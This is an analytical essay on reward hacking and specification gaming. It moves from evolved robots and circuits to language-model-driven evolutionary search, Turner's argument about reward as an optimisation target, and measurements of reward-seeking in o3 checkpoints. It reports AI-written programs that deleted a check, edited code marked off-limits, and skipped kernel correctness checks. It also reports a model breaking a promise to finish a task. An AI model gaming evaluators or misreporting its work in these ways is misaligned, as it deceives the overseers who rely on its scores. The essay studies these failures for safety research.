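The function `argpartition` rearranges the positions so that those of the $k$ highest scores come last, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only the last $k$. If the scores are 5, 1, 9, 3 and 7 and $k$ is 2, the original line returns the positions of 9 and 7. The altered line returns all five positions, and the evaluator did not check how many were returned.

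After the researchers restored the slice, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The first was about as good as some existing hand-designed policies, and the second was nearly useless. The exploit had hidden this difference and removed any pressure to improve the ordering, because the order of the tokens doesn't matter if the program keeps them all.

Poudel and colleagues then made the evaluator reject any answer that did not contain exactly the required number of different, valid positions. They write that without such a check, evolution will exploit any path that bypasses compression. Their own runs support a weaker claim, because the other two ended with policies that scored 28.9 and 20.6, even though one small deletion would have produced a much higher score.

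The same deletion appeared in a later run, in code the researchers had marked off-limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, and its standard instructions to the language model did not mention them. The evaluator in this run evidently did not enforce the count either. After 1,073 rounds, the best program was a real policy that scored 90.7. By round 1,264, a program without the slice had replaced it, scoring 95.6. Because the flaw was the same as before, this run is little evidence that evaluators contain many flaws. But it is a clear example of extra search making the result worse, as in Wahi's table of repeated draws.

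### Kernels that avoided the correctness check

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search. It was designed to speed up CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana reported very large speed-ups, but outside readers soon tested the kernels and found problems with them.

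Sakana explained in its correction that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and made the evaluation code more robust. This kind of flaw is especially useful when kernels are scored on speed, because a kernel that skips the calculation can be faster than any kernel that does it, and only the correctness check prevents it from winning.

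### What the language model adds

Random mutation could have produced the cache exploit, which needed only a short deletion, comparable to GenProg deleting a statement. The redefined list, however, needs several lines of code that fit together, including a method with the exact name that Python's length function looks up. A half-finished version would not raise the score, so selection could not build it up in stages. A fuzzer has the same difficulty finding an eight-byte value that the program checks all at once. A language model can write the whole class in one step because its training data contained many similar classes.

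Language models also bring in knowledge that the search did not have to discover. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tested three open-source systems on ten problems in computer performance. One evolved program divided work between processors using Hamilton's method, which was once used to allocate seats in the US Congress. Another run started from a random scheduler and arrived at the best published algorithm, probably because the paper was in the language model's training data. A language model could also draw on knowledge of how people usually write evaluators when it writes a candidate. This would help explain exploits like the redefined list, although none of these studies tested it directly.

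The language model also receives something that random mutation never has, which is a description of what the user wants. That may make most of its changes more honest. But selection still depends on the score, and a single exploit can be enough. If a model writes an exploit once in 1,000 programs, the chance of at least one in a run of 3,000 is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

and if the exploit scores higher than every honest program, it becomes the best result of the run.

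### Restricting edits and screening parents

Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to prevent reward hacking by restricting edits. A language model that rewrites a whole file can change how the program reads its input or reports its results, as well as the algorithm it is supposed to improve. Small edits within a fixed block give it fewer opportunities to do this. But the cache exploit was five characters long, so a limit on edit size would not have stopped it. The later run's exploit would have been stopped by confining edits to the block, if OpenEvolve had enforced that limit.

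Another approach is to let exploits occur but keep them from becoming parents. ShinkaEvolve, one of the systems that Cheng's team tested, uses only programs that pass a correctness test as parents. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) went further and had a second AI agent read each program's code after scoring. Programs that it flagged as exploits could not become parents.

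Their task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of the radii was as large as possible. They ran each condition twice, and the figures are averages:

| Model writing the programs | Access to records of earlier attempts | Programs | Flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% |
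| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The smaller model's lower output does not explain the difference, because at a rate of 7.8%, the chance that 101 independent programs would contain no exploits is less than one in a thousand. But the comparison covers only two models and one task. The smaller model also did all the flagging, so it may have missed exploits in its own programs.

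When the larger model ran without the detector, the reported sum of the radii exceeded ten billion. A short calculation shows how absurd this is. The circles' areas can't add up to more than the area of the square, so $\pi\sum r_i^2 \le 1$, and therefore

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\right)^2 \le 26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2 \le \frac{26}{\pi}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le 2.88$$

For the runs without a detector, the researchers discarded all scores above 3. This removes the absurd results, but it would not exclude circles that overlapped slightly and scored 2.64, just above the best genuine result of about 2.636.

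The detector kept exploits out of the pool of parents, but it's not clear that this led to better packings. The paper says the detector improved the larger model's results, yet that model's best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without it. The smaller model did slightly worse with the detector, which used up part of the budget. The exploits may have done little damage because the system kept five partly separate populations and drew 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring programs, so programs without exploits continued to have descendants.

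### Evolution and reinforcement learning on the same rules

The experiment by Liu and colleagues on loopholes in regulations allows a direct comparison of evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. Besides the 32 historical regulations, they used 40 invented ones, divided into two sets of 20. For the synthetic set, a language model wrote rules around a chosen type of loophole, and people checked them. The fictional set has the same rules, with the same numbers and logic, but in imaginary worlds such as a magical academy.

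Every procedure gave the same language model 60 attempts per regulation. The evolutionary search began with strategies from plain sampling. It then repeatedly chose two parents, with a preference for high scorers, had the language model combine and alter them, and kept the best of the old and new strategies. Reinforcement learning ran for ten rounds of six strategies, and after each round it adjusted the model's parameters to make the better-scoring strategies more likely. A second language model simulated the consequences of each strategy and gave it a score. The procedures found these shares of the known loopholes:

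| Procedure | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning was ahead on the historical rules, evolution was ahead on the fictional ones, and the two were almost level on the synthetic ones. On average across all 72 regulations, reinforcement learning found about 56%, evolution 55%, plain sampling 53% and repeated prompting 46%.

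The wording of the rules affected the share of loopholes found more than the choice between evolution and reinforcement learning did. Plain sampling found 44% of the loopholes in the synthetic rules but 61% when the same rules were set in imaginary worlds. The choice of language model mattered too. When Liu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with four other models, it found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes, less than evolution had found with the original model.

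The two procedures differed more in the quality of their strategies. On the historical rules, 91% of the strategies from reinforcement learning matched a known loophole, compared with 79% of those from evolution. An AI judge rated the evolved strategies as more harmful if they worked, but less specific and less feasible. Liu and colleagues attribute this to invented details about institutions. Some of the evolved strategies may therefore have scored well because the simulator accepted implausible plans, which would make them exploits of the simulator rather than the regulations.

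The procedures also differ in their lasting effects. A model that Liu and colleagues had trained only on the historical rules later found more loopholes in the invented rules than models trained on those rules directly. The best version was ahead by more than 15 percentage points. Evolution can't have this effect, because it changes only the population of strategies, not the language model.

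## What the cases have in common and where they differ

George Dantzig's diet calculation and a language model rewriting programs share little except a score that overrated some candidates. The table lists the main cases in which a search used such a flaw, and also OSS-Fuzz, where finding flaws was the purpose. In the third column, "neural network" means that neither the search nor its candidates contained one. "Gradient descent" means that there were networks, but they were not trained by gradient descent during the search.

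| Case | Search procedure | Missing ingredient | Evaluator | Flaw | Flaws sought? | Did the first fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's fleets | Changes guided by heuristics | Neural network | Simulated Traveller battles | Special cases in the rules | Welcomed | No |
| Eurisko's H59 | Changes to its own heuristics | Neural network | Worth ratings | Any heuristic could claim credit | No | Not reported |
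| Sims's walkers | Evolution | Gradient descent | Average speed in a simulator | Falling counted as walking | No | Yes |
| Krcah's jumpers | Evolution | Gradient descent | Height in a simulator | Tall bodies counted as jumpers | No | No |
| Cheney's soft robots | Evolution | Gradient descent | Distance in a simulator | Small bodies got coarse time steps | No | Apparently |
| Carbon structures | Evolution | Neural network | Energy model | Wrong energies for overlapping atoms | No | No |
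| Avida's programs | Self-replication | Neural network | Separate test of each mutant | Test differed from normal life | No | No |
| Thompson's plain wire | Evolution in hardware | Neural network | Average output voltage | Uneven measuring instrument | No | Yes |
| Layzell's radio | Evolution in hardware | Neural network | Strength and frequency of output | Received signals counted as generated | No | None reported |
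| GenProg's patches | Genetic programming | Neural network | Test suites | Weak tests, faulty scripts | No | For all but two bugs |
| Playfun in Tetris | Planner | Neural network | Bytes of game memory | Pausing preserved the score | No | None reported |
| Q\*bert player | Evolution strategy | Gradient descent | Game score | Bug in the game | No | None reported |
| Dantzig's diet | Simplex algorithm | Any learning | Weight of food without water | Wrong data, missing limits | No | No |
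| Checkerboard structures | Stepwise optimisation | Neural network | Calculated stiffness | Corner contacts too stiff | No | Mostly |
| Investment portfolios | Exact formula | Neural network | Estimated returns and risks | Estimation errors | No | No |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Genetic programming | Neural network | Aircraft simulator | Huge forces stored as zero | No | Not reported |
| Cache policies | Evolution with a language model | Gradient descent | Long-text tasks | Nobody counted the kept tokens | No | Flaw returned when unenforced |
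| OSS-Fuzz | Mutation guided by coverage | Neural network | Crashes | Errors in the tested software | Yes | Not applicable |

Each ingredient of deep learning is missing from at least one row of the table, which is enough to support the weak claim. The table can't show how often exploits occur, since most of these cases are known only because an exploit occurred.

### Applying the three tests

The rows differ in their evaluators as well as their search procedures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the procedure. Two comparisons come closer to isolating it, one of four program-repair systems and one of four ways to find loopholes in regulations. In both, the procedures gave broadly similar results, but they also drew on similar candidates, which could explain much of the agreement. Qiu and colleagues saw gaming under reinforcement learning but not under an evolution strategy,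 so the procedure can matter.

The second test is to repair the evaluator and keep the procedure. The first fix failed in six rows, but for different reasons. In both Krcah's case and Avida, the second exploit used the same mistake as the first. The portfolio formula had random errors, which no single repair removes. Only the carbon model, the diet and the Traveller rules turned out to have a separate flaw after the first fix. The column probably also makes fixes look less effective than they are, because a second exploit makes a better story and a repair that simply worked is seldom worth publishing.

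The third test is to look for flaws that a search left unused. Two of the four original cache runs and at least five of six comparable Q\*bert runs made little or no use of flaws that would have greatly raised their scores, and Traveller's designers missed the winning fleet. The presence of a flaw within reach evidently does not determine what a search will return.

### A model of what comes first

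Suppose a search draws candidates independently and stops at the first one that passes. A share $q$ of all candidates are exploits and a share $p$ are real solutions, and both kinds get the same passing score. The search returns an exploit if it draws $k$ failures and then an exploit, for any $k$, so the probability is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p-q)^k\,q = \frac{q}{p+q}$$

If one candidate in a million is an exploit and one in a billion is a real solution ($q = 10^{-6}$, $p = 10^{-9}$), the search returns an exploit 99.9% of the time and takes $1/(p+q)$ draws on average, or about a million. If a fix lowers $q$ to $10^{-10}$, the chance of an exploit drops to about 9%, but the average search takes about 900 million draws. A search with a budget of one million would nearly always return nothing.

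In this model, a stronger search finds something sooner, but the ratio of $q$ to $p$ determines what it finds. That fits GenProg, which stopped producing patches when Qi and colleagues strengthened the tests, rather than starting to produce correct ones.

A fall in $p$ can also just make a search slower. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. Evolution took five times as long after a new version of the simulator disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks reached the target anyway, by bending the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. This was an awkward but legitimate way to move the arm, and apparently no exploit was easier to find.

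### Counting patches

Program repair is the best place to check the model, because the systems stop at the first patch that passes and researchers can inspect the others. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied SPR and Prophet on the 69 real bugs in GenProg's benchmark. For 45 of the bugs, none of the search spaces they tried contained a correct patch. In those cases $p$ is zero, and any patch that passes is wrong however the system searches.

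For the other 24 bugs, they let each system run for 12 hours and collected every patch that passed. The counts of patches below are SPR's:

| Programs | Passing patches | Correct patches | SPR's first passing patch was correct | Prophet's first passing patch was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 197 | 15 | 9 of 12 bugs | 10 of 13 bugs |
| All others | 2,558 | 8 | 2 of 9 bugs | 5 of 9 bugs |

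A randomly chosen passing patch would be wrong 92% of the time for PHP and 99.7% for the other programs. PHP had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program, so the model predicts its lower error rate, although the programs differ in other ways too.

Both systems did much better than a random draw from the pool, partly because some bugs account for most of the wrong patches, while for three PHP bugs every passing patch was correct. But the order of the search also mattered. SPR searches the same range of patches as Prophet but follows hand-written priorities instead of learned ones, and its first passing patch was correct for fewer bugs. Information beyond the tests can therefore affect which patch a search finds, as well as how soon it finds one.

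Giving a system more candidates to choose from is different from searching harder, and it can backfire. Long and Rinard let Prophet change ten times as many statements, in more ways. Outside PHP, this raised the number of bugs with a correct patch among the candidates from 6 to 11. But the number for which Prophet returned a correct patch first fell from 5 to 2, and for PHP it fell from 10 to 4. The larger set took longer to test, and it contained more wrong patches that passed the tests before Prophet reached a correct one.

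### Robots that looped towards a lamp

The idea that search favours common solutions applies to legitimate solutions as well as exploits. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small wheeled robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had a network with four weights, and robots that reached the lamp more often passed copies of their weights to others more often. The network's only input was whether the left light sensor was brighter than the right. In the textbook solution, the robot always turns towards the brighter side. Many of the evolved robots instead kept turning in one direction, tightening or widening the curve according to the light, until they looped to the lamp.

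Lehman and colleagues write that the settings that produce this spinning take up an extremely large part of the search space, and the textbook solution a tiny part. They give no figures, and the original paper mentions a larger share only as one possible reason. Each weight was a whole number from −8 to 7, so there are $16^4 = 65{,}536$ possible settings. Roughly 70% of these turn the robot the same way whichever sensor is brighter, and about 10% always turn it towards the brighter side. Many settings in both groups would never reach the lamp, so the ratio of the two types among working controllers could be quite different.

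The looping robots also seem to have scored higher. They went faster than robots running the hand-designed controller, which Watson and colleagues could use only at moderate speed because a fast robot moved too far between sensor readings. The result is therefore consistent with the model but doesn't separate the effect of a large share from that of a good score.

Simulations in biology do separate them. Many different RNA sequences fold into the same structure, so random mutations produce some structures far more often than others. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, simulated evolving populations and recorded how long each new structure took to appear. The time was roughly inversely proportional to the share of mutations that led to the structure, and they estimate that it varied by ten orders of magnitude. They then made two structures fitter than the starting one.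 The structure that mutations produced more often was much more likely to take over, even when the other was much fitter.

*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* cites evidence from models of RNA, protein complexes and a yeast gene network that common forms also tend to be simple. If exploits are usually simpler than honest solutions, as Lehman and colleagues believe, they may often be more common too, though none of this work measured exploits.

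### Paths and unequal scores

The model assumes independent draws, but most of the searches in the table build on their earlier candidates. Their chance of finding an exploit depends on how common exploits are among the next small changes, which can be very different from how common they are overall. Schaper and Louis found RNA structures that were common overall but that no single mutation could reach from the starting structure. A target that is rare overall can also be easy to reach in small steps. A fuzzer that gets credit for each correct byte soon reaches a value that blind sampling would almost never hit, and evolution had a similarly gradual path to Sims's falling towers.

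The assumption of equal scores is just as important. Take the repaired evaluator, with $q = 10^{-10}$, and suppose that the search doesn't stop at the first success but draws $10^{11}$ candidates and returns the best. The probability that it meets at least one exploit is

$$1-(1-10^{-10})^{10^{11}} \approx 0.99995$$

A stronger search can change what is found, and whether it helps depends on which kind of candidate scores highest. If exploits score higher than real solutions, a search that continues past its first success will almost certainly return an exploit, although one that stopped there would have done so only 9% of the time. If real solutions score higher, continuing makes it almost certain that the result is real. Krcah's pole scored higher than the real solutions it competed with, and a kernel that skips its calculation can do the same. With the optimiser's curse, random errors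 are enough to give the wrong candidate the highest score.

### A theorem about objectives

The candidates in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues are policies, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

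$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with every slight change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on the current state and action, not on earlier history, that every state is reachable, and that there are at least two actions. It still holds when the set is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets contain open sets too.

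The proof is short if policies may depend on the past. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, and take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. Consider a mixture that chooses between them at the start, picking the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. Its value rises steadily under both rewards as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. Any policy $\pi$ therefore has the same true value as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$, and the same proxy value as the mixture at some $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were different, the mixture halfway between them would be better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, which unhackability rules out. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

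Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable. But if it can vary the rooms from day to day, it could clean the kitchen every day and the attic on 40% of days, which is worth 1.4 rooms a day to the owner but earns a reward of only 0.4. Cleaning just the attic every day is worth 1 and earns 1, so the worse policy gets the higher reward.

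Finite sets of policies do allow other unhackable proxies, on a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to the original statement. If we represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. Patches, circuits and fleet designs form finite sets, so the impossibility result doesn't cover them, but the exploits show that their scores were hackable anyway.

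The theorem is about objectives because its definition only compares two policies. Skalse and colleagues explicitly make no assumption about how a search gets from one to the other, and one of their opening examples is Layzell's evolved radio. The result for a given pair of rewards is therefore the same for an evolutionary algorithm, a planner and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, provided they choose from the same policies.

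A score can also be right while the simulator behind it is wrong, as it was for Sims's twitching swimmers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a matching result for simulators, on the same kind of policy sets, but finds no matching guarantee for finite ones. It does give a limit within which the damage stays small. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the simulator puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Then the simulator and reality never rank two policies in opposite orders by more than $\varepsilon$ each, as long as the effective planning horizon is no longer than

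$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, an error of 1% allows about 11 steps and an error of 0.1% allows about 33, so making the simulator ten times as accurate only triples the safe horizon.

Neither theorem shows whether a given search will reach the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some obscure policy would wash no dishes and solve climate change, although no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for reinforcement learning and saw reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Nearly any imperfect reward is hackable under the strict definition, so the rewards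 in the other four settings were probably hackable too, even though no hacking was seen there.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what engineers worry about, but it describes the policy that a perfect search would reach. A search that stops early can still do well, as Wahi's example of repeated draws showed.

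### Honest results and lasting repairs

Many searches that used crude scores have produced what their designers wanted. Peter Bentley evolved tables using separate scores for qualities such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. Lehman and colleagues report that someone built one of the designs and that it stayed in use for nearly two decades. The scores left out much that matters in furniture, but they covered enough that an object that did well on all of them was a usable table. This counts against the claim that any imperfect score leads to exploits, but it is compatible with the narrower claim about candidates whose scores are too high.

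Other successes are harder to classify. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with no way to sense where the trail ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too far and pay a small penalty. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Lehman and colleagues list this as a valid solution. But a fixed count would presumably fail on a longer trail, and a designer who wanted general trail-following might call it an exploit.

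Some repairs also ended the problem. In the video game NERO, players placed walls around evolving robots to teach them to go round obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. Once the developers fixed the little-known bug in the game engine that made this possible, the robots went round. Randomising the order of food and poison also ended the problem in the learning experiment, and Csmith found no errors in the optimising stages of CompCert that a proof covered. Evidently, an evaluator can have no flaws left that a particular search can reach.

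### How far "generic" is earned

"Generic" is a fair description of where exploits can occur. Searches have found them with and without neural networks, gradients, randomness and learning, and in simulators, physical hardware, test suites and tables of food.

The cases don't justify using "gaming is generic" as a forecast. Some runs exploited a flaw that other runs did not, and some imperfect scores led to good designs. Exploits depended on the search as well as the score. The evaluator has to overrate a candidate, and the search has to be able to generate that candidate and either reach it before an intended solution or rank it higher. Prophet and SPR used the same tests on the same patches but differed in how often the first patch they returned was wrong. To predict gaming in a new system, we would need to know how it generates candidates as well as how it scores them.

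## What the cases imply for trained neural networks

Writers on AI risk cited evolved circuits and Eurisko years before language models began to cheat on coding tests. They drew conclusions from these cases about systems far more capable than an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 50 circuits. Whether the cases support those conclusions depends on how much a trained network resembles the search that produced it.

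### Bostrom's circuits and Yudkowsky's Eurisko

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a proposal to make very capable AI safe by building it as a tool that only searches for solutions and leaves people to act on them. He objects that a powerful search might return a solution that meets the user's formal criterion in a radically unintended way. He describes Thompson's tone discriminator and Layzell's radio to show that even simple searches can surprise their users.

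The radio supports his objection well, since it scored as an oscillator without oscillating. Thompson's circuit supports it less well, because it did what Thompson wanted, though in a way nobody expected. Bostrom also writes that some evolved circuits sensed whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them. The circuits only used the oscilloscope as a path to zero volts, so "sensed" makes the effect of a missing electrical connection sound like a reaction to being watched.

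Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, used Eurisko to discuss self-improvement rather than loopholes. In his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he asks why a program that could modify its own heuristics, including the ones that did the modifying, stalled instead of improving without limit. Eurisko's heuristic H59, which got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries, would have suited an argument about loopholes.

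An earlier Yudkowsky essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), bears more directly on trained networks because it describes how a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that pursue another. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people eat sugar because they like it, not because they have calculated how it will affect their number of grandchildren.

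### The inference in steps

The usual inference from the old cases to future AI can be set out like this:

1. A search against a score can select candidates that the score overrates, even if nothing in the search represents the flaw or the designer's intention.
2. The scores that developers use to train neural networks overrate some behaviour.
3. Training a neural network is a search against such a score.
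4. A more capable system can produce more kinds of behaviour, including more of the kinds that the score overrates.
5. Therefore, unless the scoring improves as well, more capable systems will exploit more flaws.

The evolved creatures, circuits and patches establish the first premise. The second is very plausible because SWE-bench has weak tests and developers also use tests of this kind in training. The third is true of any training that adjusts a network to raise a score.

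The conclusion needs more than the fourth premise, because a more capable system can also produce more honest solutions. If honest solutions become easier to find at a faster rate than exploits do, the share of exploits falls. The word "system" is also ambiguous. In the third premise the training procedure does the searching, but the conclusion seems to be about the trained network. For example, the evolutionary algorithm found the simulator bug that Sims's swimmers exploited by twitching, and the swimmers themselves did no searching.

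### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote the best-known argument against treating a trained network as a search for reward, the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. It concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In the simplest of these, after the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$, the algorithm changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

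$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes that action, the gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The reward $R$ determines how far the parameters move. The network does not have to receive $R$ as an input, predict it or represent it.

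Turner therefore suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because its training hasn't reinforced choosing actions for the sake of the button.

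Training selects for networks that get a lot of reward. Turner argues that this doesn't mean the networks will aim at reward, because evolution selected for reproductive fitness and did not produce animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

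Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but only if it explores every possibility. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Training can't reinforce an exploit that the network never tries, just as an evolutionary algorithm can't select a candidate that no mutation produces.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner criticised the idea of AI as a maximiser of outcomes, calling it an unnatural frame for the properties we want from a very capable agent. Two posts from late 2022, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* and *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, apply the criticism to planning. If an agent searches for the plan an evaluator rates highest, the evaluator has to be right about every plan the agent can find,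 and a more capable agent will find more plans that the evaluator overrates.

In Turner's example, a mother wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. In the second case, the child gains from any plan that would fool the mother. A child who cares about working hard may misjudge what counts as hard work, but has no reason to search for mistakes in anyone's judgement.

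Turner accepts what planners and exact optimisers show about searching for the highest score, but objects that a trained network doesn't have to work that way. If Turner is right, Playfun's pause in Tetris is poor evidence about what a trained network will do, even though it is good evidence about planners.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's 2019 post *Selection vs Control* gives a way to distinguish the two searches. A selection process can try any candidate, get feedback on it and try another, and only its final output matters. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to steer along a single path, and each move affects which moves are possible later.

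A thermostat is a controller that works without search, keeping a room warm by correcting each deviation rather than comparing possible futures. A chess program is also a controller, since it has to play the actual game move by move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Demski calls this kind of internal search the best known way to build very powerful controllers. The search can only be as good as the controller's model of the world.

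Selection is also often used to produce controllers. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar arrangement in animals and firms, where a slow outer process such as death or bankruptcy shapes a fast inner learner whose goal may be misguided. In Sims's experiment, evolution was the selection process and each creature was a controller. Playfun was a controller that contained a selection process, because it compared simulated futures before every step.

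Most of the non-neural cases are therefore evidence about selection. They support claims about training neural networks more directly than claims about what a trained network does. If the trained network also searches through plans and picks the one with the best predicted score, the evidence from planners applies to it too. Demski offers no formal definition and says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction, which depends partly on how we analyse a system. Natural selection, for instance, is clearly selection, but it can't discard its failures and present only the final result.

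### Reinforcing an exploit without wanting reward

Turner's red-object example assumes that reward always accompanies the intended result, but an exploit gives reward without that result. If a network sometimes gets a high reward by special-casing a test, training no longer favours doing the task as much as getting the reward. It favours special-casing, even if the network does not have reward as a goal. *Physics of RL* describes this more generally as the behavioural selection model, in which patterns of thought that go with high reward become more common during training.

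A simplified rule that describes both evolution and basic reinforcement learning multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by its score and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. Suppose an honest behaviour scores 1.0, an exploit scores 1.2, and the exploit starts at a frequency of 1 in 1,000. After $t$ rounds, the odds of the exploit against the honest behaviour are

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 1.2^{\,t}$$

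The exploit's frequency passes 50% in round 38. If that frequency starts at zero and nothing introduces the exploit later, it stays at zero. The reply to Turner is right that selection is enough to spread an exploit, but the exploit has to occur first, as Turner points out.

In a later defence of the essay, written as TurnTrout, Turner accepts that language models often game their tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers to tests. Turner calls this specification gaming and says the 2022 essay was only about something different, reward optimisation, in which an AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. On this reading, the essay does not dispute the five-step inference as a claim about gaming, but rejects the further conclusion that the trained network will pursue a high score for its own sake.

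Turner also concedes a mistake in the defence. In 2022 Turner argued that a network would know nothing about reward early in training, so there would be no reward-seeking thoughts to reinforce. But language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. Turner's proposed test would require a model to choose reward without task completion more than 70% of the time, and to try to influence the reward signal itself. Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had many opportunities to modify its own reward function and did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

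Another dispute is about which reinforcement-learning algorithms the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of them. Gwern's point is strongest for systems that plan by searching for high-value moves, as AlphaZero does in chess. In a note added to the original essay in 2023, Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods without such planning.

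### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research have since tried to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call such dependence reward-seeking. Their method trains two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

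$$\text{grader gap} = r(\text{grader for},\ \text{leaders against}) - r(\text{grader against},\ \text{leaders for})$$

where $r$ is how often a copy uses comprehensions rather than loops. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always followed the leaders would have −100, and one that ignored both would have zero. Teaching the model only what the grader wanted would not be enough, since the model might assume that the user wanted the same thing.

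Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the model's preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended more on what it thought the grader rewarded. In one test, the model could finish the task only by breaking an explicit promise not to use a restricted tool.

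As a check, they measured models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to game their tasks. The gap was 86 points for one based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned gaming less thoroughly.

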